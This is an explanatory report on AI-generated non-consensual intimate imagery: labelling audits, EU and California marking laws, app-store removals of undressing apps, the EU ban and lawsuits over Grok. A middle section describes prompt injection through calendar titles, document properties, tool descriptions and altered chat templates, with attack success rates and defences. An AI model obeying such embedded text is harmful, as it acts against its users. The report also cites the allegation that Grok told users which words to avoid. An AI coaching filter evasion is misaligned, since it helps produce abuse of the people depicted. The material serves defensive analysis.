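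Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

Much of the failure comes from mismatched formats. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), by the news media standards body IPTC, compares the metadata each generator writes with the metadata each platform reads. OpenAI and Google put the disclosure in a C2PA manifest but use different versions of the standard. Meta puts it in a simpler tag, which IPTC maintains.

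| Platform | OpenAI's files | Google's files | Meta's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Not labelled |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Not labelled | Labelled |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Some labelled |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that every generator write both formats. This would help LinkedIn recognise Meta's files and Pinterest recognise Google's, without either platform changing its software.

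A label appears only if every step works. If the steps succeed independently, the share of AI content that gets a label is:

*L* = *p*(marked) × *p*(mark survives) × *p*(platform reads it) × *p*(platform shows it)

If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, *L* is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Every company added to the chain is another point where the origin record can be lost. Adding filters, by contrast, improves the odds of stopping a harmful request, because only one filter has to catch it.

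These audits used content from large companies that had promised to mark it, but content found on the platforms may come from generators that add no mark. Science Feedback (2026) found visible labels on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its European study, while AI Forensics found them on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok search results. The two figures cover different material, and people who spread misinformation have more reason to avoid a label.

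A label also does little for someone depicted in NCII, because the picture is still abusive even when viewers know that AI made it. The record could help that person find out which company's generator produced the picture. If the company has kept its logs, it might then be able to identify the account.

### Ratings that depend on the uploader's honesty

Much of the metadata that platforms use is unsigned and comes from the uploader. An adult-content tag lets a site hide a picture from children or people who have not asked to see it. A maturity rating does the same for a whole model or chatbot. Both work well when the uploader wants the right audience to find the work, but someone whose upload breaks the rules has a reason to choose a milder rating.

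Suppose a site holds 900 permitted adult images and 100 non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Uploaders tag 95% of the permitted images and 10% of the NCII.

| | Permitted adult pictures | NCII |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged, so the filter hides them | 855 | 10 |
| Untagged, so the filter shows them | 45 | 90 |

The filter hides 865 of the 1,000 pictures, so its operator could truthfully report that it catches 86.5% of sexual content, even though it misses 90% of the NCII. The low rate of explicit tags on Civitai's models of real people would fit this pattern.

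Commercial uploaders may also fail to disclose AI use. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection software, flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of those disclosed it. The company has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its detector may have made mistakes. But even if half the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%.

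A platform can rely less on creators' honesty by checking the content itself. In 2026, YouTube moved from relying on creators' declarations to adding labels automatically, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). Creators also have less reason to hide their use of AI because a label does not make YouTube recommend a video less or stop it from earning money.

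### Marking duties in Europe and California

Companies once promised to mark AI content voluntarily, but the European Union and California now require it.

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of new generative systems in the EU | Mark outputs so that software can detect them |
| 2 August 2026 | Large providers in California | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool |
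| 30 September 2026 | All providers with a publicly accessible system in California, with a few exemptions | Hidden marks and a free tool for checking them |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems already on the EU market before August | The same marking duty as for new systems |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms in California | Detect origin data and do not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites in California that offer generative models for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that lack the required marks |
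| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras and other capture devices sold in California | Offer a hidden mark |

The EU duty to mark AI-generated content comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Existing systems had four extra months to comply (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*), but that period has ended. Companies don't have to mark older content, although the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

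That disclosure duty does not apply to most people who make NCII. The Act's definition of a deployer, which IPTC (2026) quotes, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a sexual picture of a classmate therefore has no duty under this article to label it, though the generator's provider must still mark the output.

The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to comply. For images, audio and video, it calls for both signed metadata and a watermark people cannot notice. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code calls only for a watermark, and it exempts very short texts. By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their detection tools work together, for example by adding a public marker to each file that shows which detector to use. Fact-checkers now have to upload a picture to each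 company's detector in turn.

According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the code's section on marking by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not on the list, but the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

The code is weakest on preserving the record, where the audits found many of the failures. It commits the makers of generators to write the record, but only encourages those that also run a platform to preserve it. The code also lets companies limit text detectors to verified experts as long as the results are unreliable. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the law but was disappointed that the public had no effective detection tools.

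California's AI disclosure law took effect on 2 August 2026 and covered providers with more than a million monthly users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) notes that state authorities can seek penalties but individuals cannot sue under it. Eight weeks later a new act, SB 1000, removed the user threshold. It also dropped the duty to offer a visible label but kept the requirement for a hidden one, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The hidden label must identify the provider, the system and the time, and must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible.

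Platforms and hosts, in the middle of the chain, also have duties. A 2025 act will require large platforms to detect origin data that follows a recognised standard, according to CalMatters. From 1 January 2027, another act forbids them to knowingly strip such data, as far as this is technically feasible (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*). Mayer Brown (2025) describes the rule for sites that offer models for download, which could affect hosts such as Hugging Face but covers only systems that a host knows to be non-compliant. Mayer Brown's account predates SB 1000.

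Open-weight models remain difficult to cover. If a developer put its private key in the download, anyone could sign any picture in the developer's name. The EU code therefore exempts models that people run locally from its key-security rule. It also asks open-source providers only to warn users against removing metadata marks. A watermark trained into the weights is harder to switch off, but further training might remove it.

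### Why a model may obey a calendar title

A language model can mistake a calendar entry titled "Cancel all my meetings" for an instruction more easily than a person can, because the model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens.

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What's on today?" The assistant's software combines the company's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's question and the calendar entries into one text. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can add to that text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But the model follows this order only because of its training, and no separate mechanism stops it from following an instruction in an invitation.

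Metadata can reach a model in several other ways:

- A document's properties may include a title or a comment that its author wrote and readers rarely open. An assistant that summarises the document may receive these fields as well as the pages.
- A tool description tells an agent what a tool does and how to use it. The agent has to follow some of it, such as a rule about how to write dates, so an instruction to do something harmful can look like part of the manual. The agent may read the descriptions of all its connected tools, including those it never uses.
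- A chat template is a short program stored with many downloadable models. It arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. Somebody who republishes a model with an altered template can add text to every conversation without changing the weights.

A filter that checks only the user's prompt would pass "What's on today?" and miss any instruction hidden in text that a template adds afterward. Checking the complete input would improve coverage, but the hidden instruction may be as ordinary as "forward this message". Whether the instruction is harmful depends on who had the right to give it, which the words alone don't show. Filters for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) have a similar problem with consent.

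### Tests of hidden instructions and defences

*MCPTox* (2025) measured the problem for tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The test used 45 working tool servers with 353 real tools, and 1,312 cases in which one tool's description contained a malicious instruction to misuse another, legitimate tool.

Across 20 models, the highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because they follow instructions better. Even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases, so most of the unsuccessful attacks failed for other reasons. The models are now old, so these rates don't describe current ones. The cases were also written for the test, so they don't show how common malicious descriptions are.

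Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, examined calendar invitations, emails and shared documents that reach Google's Gemini assistants. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as a high or critical risk to users, which does not mean that 73% of attacks succeeded. They estimated that suitable defences could lower the risk to medium or below. Google added protections after they reported the problem.

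Some defences mark outside text more clearly, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or use a classifier to detect those instructions. These can stop known attacks but are less reliable against an attacker who adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and related attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

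Another approach limits what untrusted text can change. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules before making it.

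If the user asks only for today's schedule, an instruction in a calendar title cannot make the system add a step that sends an email. The title can still contain false information that the assistant repeats. The design also protects less against a malicious tool description than against a malicious invitation, because the planning model has to know what the tools do. In a standard test, the system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for one without the protection.

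### Keeping the record without trusting the text

Origin records fail to protect people when one company writes them and the next deletes them or cannot read them, whereas hidden instructions cause harm when every company passes them along intact and none checks them. The obvious remedies therefore conflict, because deleting all metadata on upload also removes the origin records, and preserving it all lets the hidden instructions through.

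The makers of the photo app could avoid this by treating the fields differently:

1. When a user uploads a photograph, the app checks any signed origin record and saves the result.
2. It removes free text, such as the title and comments, before the captioning model receives the file.
3. It passes on only the fields the model needs, in a fixed format, such as a date.
4. After editing, it signs a new record that refers to the old one.

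The order matters because deleting the title changes the file and can invalidate the original signature. The EU code is compatible with this approach because it asks providers to keep existing marks on material users upload, but allows legitimate processing that has to replace them.

The signature is also no reason to obey the text, because an attacker can obtain a certificate and sign a record that contains an instruction. The check will then correctly confirm that the attacker wrote it. An app that has to show the title to people can store it separately and display it as plain text, after the same abuse check it applies to other content that users share.

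## App stores, payment firms and legal duties

The photo app also depends on companies that never handle its pictures. An app store distributes it, a payment firm collects its subscriptions, an advertising network brings it customers and a web host runs its site. Any of them can stop dealing with the app's makers, and users cannot override that decision. The companies seldom know what people make with the app, and the law requires only some of them to find out.

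### Cutting off a product without seeing its pictures

| Company | What it can see | What it can cut off | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app, its description, its age rating and complaints | The listing, search results, updates and in-app purchases | What people make after they install the app |
| Payment firm | The seller's line of business, the amounts and disputed charges | The seller's income from customers | Whether a payment bought a holiday picture or NCII |
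| Advertising network | The advertisement and the page it leads to | Visitors from advertisements, and income from showing them | What the product does after the click |
| Web host | Traffic, complaints and, if it looks, stored files | The servers that the site runs on | Whether the person in a picture agreed to it |

These companies can usually only keep a product or drop it. Suppose the photo app makes a million pictures a month and 1% of them are NCII. Dropping the app would prevent 10,000 abusive pictures, but also 990,000 harmless ones. An output filter that blocks 90% of the NCII and 1% of everything else would stop 9,000 abusive pictures and 9,900 harmless ones. An app store therefore does less damage by threatening to remove the app unless its makers add a filter. A site that exists only to undress people has no harmless use to protect, so dropping it is simpler.

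A card payment passes through several companies, including the customer's bank, a card network and the seller's bank. There are few card networks, so a seller who loses access to one has few alternatives. Pressure from payment companies contributed to Civitai's ban on AI models of real people. Such pressure doesn't directly affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home, and sellers can turn to cryptocurrency.

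Cutting off payments to an app can also affect free use, because the operator still has to pay for the computing power that generates pictures. Advertising revenue can replace those payments. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 study of undressing apps, describes one that gave users up to four free videos a day if they watched advertisements. An advertising network can therefore both bring customers to such an app and fund what they make.

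### The undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores

The Tech Transparency Project is the research arm of an American non-profit, Campaign for Accountability. Its researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, as well as dozens of apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC.

They used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. With image and video generators, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to show her partly or completely nude. With face-swap apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body. They used only free features. Some apps had no free features but advertised templates for showing women in various states of undress.

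| | Google Play | Apple App Store |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing apps available on 21 January 2026 | 55 | 47 |
| Removed soon after the researchers shared their list | 31 | 27 or 28 |

Both stores offered 38 of these apps, so there were 64 different ones. According to an analytics firm, the apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $35 million. The download figure does not show how many people used the apps to undress someone, because many were general picture editors or face-swap tools.

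Apple's and Google's app stores already prohibited apps that undress people in pictures. Google's rules ban apps that claim to do this, even as a joke, and Apple's ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material". But reviewers see an app before most people have used it, and they rely on the developer for much of what they know about it. Developers also supply the information behind age ratings, and one app that undressed a test picture was rated for ages 9 and over in Apple's store and 13 and over in Google's.

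Another app, marketed as a way to try on clothes, detected that it had generated a nude image. It blurred the image and displayed a warning, but the user could tap to see it. The classifier had worked, yet the check was not an enforcement point because the user could bypass it.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps, although the researchers counted 27. It also warned other developers that they could be removed from the store. Google first said it had suspended several apps, and within hours it had removed 31. Some developers made changes when the researchers asked them for comment. The maker of the clothes app acknowledged the problem and updated its Android version to check both uploaded and finished pictures more strictly, but said the iPhone version would take longer. Another developer said it had removed or restricted templates such as its lingerie and bikini effects.

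Despite the removals, the stores were still approving some undressing apps when the researchers looked again in April, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). The stores' own advertisements and search suggestions sometimes led people to the apps. Google replied that it investigates reported violations, while Apple reportedly declined to comment. In May, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 American organisations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies.

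The January study looked for offending apps, so it can't show what share of picture apps will undress people. A working paper from Cornell and Georgetown universities gives that share for face-swap apps. Indicator reports that the university researchers tested 155 of these apps from the two stores by hand, and 109 (70%) could make non-consensual nude pictures. Another 16 blocked some attempts, and the remaining 30 apparently blocked every one.

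### The EU's ban

Under public pressure, app stores acted against nudification apps that were already on sale. The European Union's ban puts a duty on the companies that supply such systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one. The EU adopted the law on 8 July 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

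The EU AI Act bans putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if the system produces realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

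Companies that supply a system, which the Act calls providers, can break the rule in two ways. The recitals of European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, describe them as follows:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

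The recitals list measures from most stages of the pipeline, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output filters, abuse detection and a way for people to report problems. A provider does not need all of them, but its measures must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The recitals do not settle whether loading an adapter or running a short fine-tuning job counts as a significant modification, which will matter for open models.

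A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make prohibited material. A company that uses an image editor with weak safeguards for ordinary advertising does not break it, even if the editor produces a prohibited image by accident. Like the Act's duty to disclose deepfakes, the ban does not apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, though criminal law may.

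The ban is also narrower than some descriptions suggest. It does not cover a realistic picture of a real adult in a bikini if no intimate parts or sexual activity are visible. Much of what Grok produced in January 2026 was of this kind. The Tech Transparency Project's count of 64 apps includes apps that put women in bikinis as well as apps that made them nude, so some might be lawful in the EU even though Google's store rules forbid them.

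The European Commission can supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms, while national authorities supervise many others. The Commission's guidelines are still in draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that it is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to follow the rule before they know exactly how the Commission will interpret it.

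Nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation had counted more than 38 million visits to these sites worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have closed was subject to Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, but the result is consistent with the risk that a site run from another continent will ignore a European fine.

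The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop undressing tools from spreading through their services. The ban does not name app stores or advertising networks, but these companies have offices and income in Europe, so authorities can reach them more easily than they can reach an anonymous website.

### Duties to remove pictures and crimes of making them

In the United States, the Take It Down Act applies after somebody has made a picture. It makes publishing NCII, including AI-generated NCII, a crime. The president signed it in May 2025, and platforms that carry users' posts had a year to set up a removal procedure, according to International Business Times UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. They must now remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

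The person depicted can say they did not consent, but they have to find the picture first, and strangers may save copies before it is removed. A duty to remove identical copies also leaves altered ones online, unless the platform uses a perceptual hash that can match them. The removal duty does not require a developer, a host or the photo app to prevent the picture from being made, and it does not clearly apply to an adapter, which contains numbers rather than pictures.

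In England and Wales, the law puts a duty on the user instead. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making an intimate picture of an adult without consent and of asking someone else to make one. These offences cover the teenager whom the EU ban leaves out, even if the teenager never shares the picture. The police are unlikely to learn of it in that case, however.

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would also ban making and supplying nudification tools. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced earlier that year, contained a separate offence for image generators made to produce CSAM. Rules for tools designed to cause harm do not cover a general picture editor with weak filters, but the EU's requirement for reasonable safeguards does.

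| Measure | Who has to obey | Stage it affects | Who or what it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Providers and professional users | Release, product and generation | People making pictures for private purposes |
| Take It Down Act | People who publish NCII and platforms that carry it | Sharing and removal | Training, hosting of models and generation |
| UK offences of making and requesting | The person who makes or requests the picture | The request | The developer, the host and the app's maker |
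| UK tool ban, as announced | Makers and suppliers of undressing tools | Release and product | General editors with weak safeguards |

Each measure depends on different evidence. A regulator can test an image editor before anyone complains, but a platform acting on requests needs a complaint, and a prosecutor has to connect a picture to the person who made it. The marking duties in the EU and California could help prosecutors make that connection if the picture still has its origin record.

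### What Virginia and Oregon allege about Grok

Virginia and Oregon are using older consumer protection laws, which apply to what a company tells its customers. On 23 November 2026 they became the first states to sue over Grok's sexual images, according to *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The defendants include SpaceX, X Corp. and the companies formerly called xAI. Both cases are unresolved.

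The states allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safety and failed to put adequate safeguards in place. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia's complaint accuses them of removing industry-standard safeguards and promoting a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. The complaint also alleges that state investigators found the moderation inconsistent and that Grok told users which words to avoid. According to Virginia, limiting image features to subscribers let the company profit from abusive pictures without stopping them.

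In a statement, X's safety team blamed people who deliberately broke the terms of service and worked to get around the safeguards, but did not directly address the lawsuits. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the company also said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and was still testing them. SpaceX has itself sued at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM.

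*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) compares Virginia's and Oregon's legal claims. Virginia's case concerns what the companies said and concealed about their safeguards. Oregon makes similar claims but also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. In later cases, a company that promises nothing about safety would have less to misrepresent, but Oregon's broader claim could still apply to it.

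The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total depends heavily on how the courts count violations. Oregon has asked its court to count every misleading statement, omission and unfair practice separately. Both states also want orders forcing the companies to change their conduct. An order would repeat the gap left by the company's own restrictions in January if it named only the editing feature on X instead of covering every product that uses the model.

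The City of Baltimore (2026) made a similar consumer protection argument in March. More than a dozen individuals have also sued, saying that Grok made sexual images of them without consent. In a British case brought by a member of parliament, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI images cannot breach anyone's privacy. If courts accept that argument, privacy law would offer little protection against images that viewers know are fake.

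### Senator Hassan's questions to Hugging Face

Legislators can also ask companies for an explanation. Senator Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its findings, and requested answers by 20 August.

She asked for figures that outsiders cannot collect, including how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make NCII and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. She also asked what review a Space went through before it became public, and how someone shown in a picture could report the tool that made it.

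Hassan also asked whether Hugging Face had ever tried the platform-wide filtering that it called technically impossible, and what exactly had prevented it. An answer could show whether the obstacle was a technical limit or a decision not to spend the money. However, a single senator in the minority party cannot compel a company to answer such a letter.

### Lawful adult content and due process

A private company can drop a customer without proving anything to a court. Developers may learn only that they broke a policy and have no independent body to appeal to. This is a serious problem for a business that could close if it lost access to a card network or an app store.

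A single test is also weak evidence against an app with a reasonable filter. If the filter catches 90% of attempts to undress somebody, a tester who makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. If the stores removed apps after one such success, they would eventually remove every general picture editor. The Tech Transparency Project reported whether apps produced such pictures, not how often they did. One developer called the result a "potential edge case or enforcement gap". That could be true of a filter that usually works, but it doesn't excuse an app with no filter.

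The EU's requirement that the result be reproducible is fairer. An app store could apply the same idea by repeating a fixed set of tests, publishing the failure rate it accepts, and giving developers a short time to fix ordinary faults. It could still immediately suspend any app that openly advertises undressing people.

Payment firms can also push sites to remove lawful material. Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors, and 404 Media reported that it also removed some kinds of fetish content, which need not depict a real person. A payment firm gains little by defending an unpopular seller and may lose a lot if the seller causes a scandal, so it has a reason to ban a whole subject even when its main concern is consent.

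Payment firms could ask for the same proof of consent that the EU ban requires, instead of banning adult content. The ban allows an AI system intended for sexual pictures of real people if the system has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent, and it does not restrict sexual pictures of adults who don't exist. Checking consent records would mean collecting sensitive personal data, and a forged record could still pass.

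### The burden on open research

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a European organisation that studies automated systems, warned in April that a ban could restrict open-source AI more than intended. It argued that providers and deployers who take suitable precautions, and whose systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes, should not be liable when someone else gets around those precautions.

The final law addresses much of this by requiring only reasonable measures and by making a provider's duties over later misuse depend on how it released the system. Its recitals also protect research on what models can do and, where national law permits, tests that generate illegal material to check whether a system complies.

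A small research group may still find it hard to know when its precautions are adequate. It could respond by withholding its model, which would also prevent other researchers from examining it for flaws. The law's flexibility is a drawback for people depicted in NCII too, because a developer can take every reasonable precaution before release and still be unable to stop a modified copy afterwards.

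Duties on hosts raise a problem of scale. Spending five minutes reviewing each of Hugging Face's 1.5 million Spaces would take one person 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. Most Spaces have nothing to do with editing pictures of people, so a duty to review all of them would mostly burden harmless projects. A duty to test the popular image editors would cover far fewer Spaces, and a program could do much of the testing.

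Lawmakers could also require less of a host that only stores a research model than of one that runs an image editor for visitors, since only the host running the editor receives prompts and pictures to filter.
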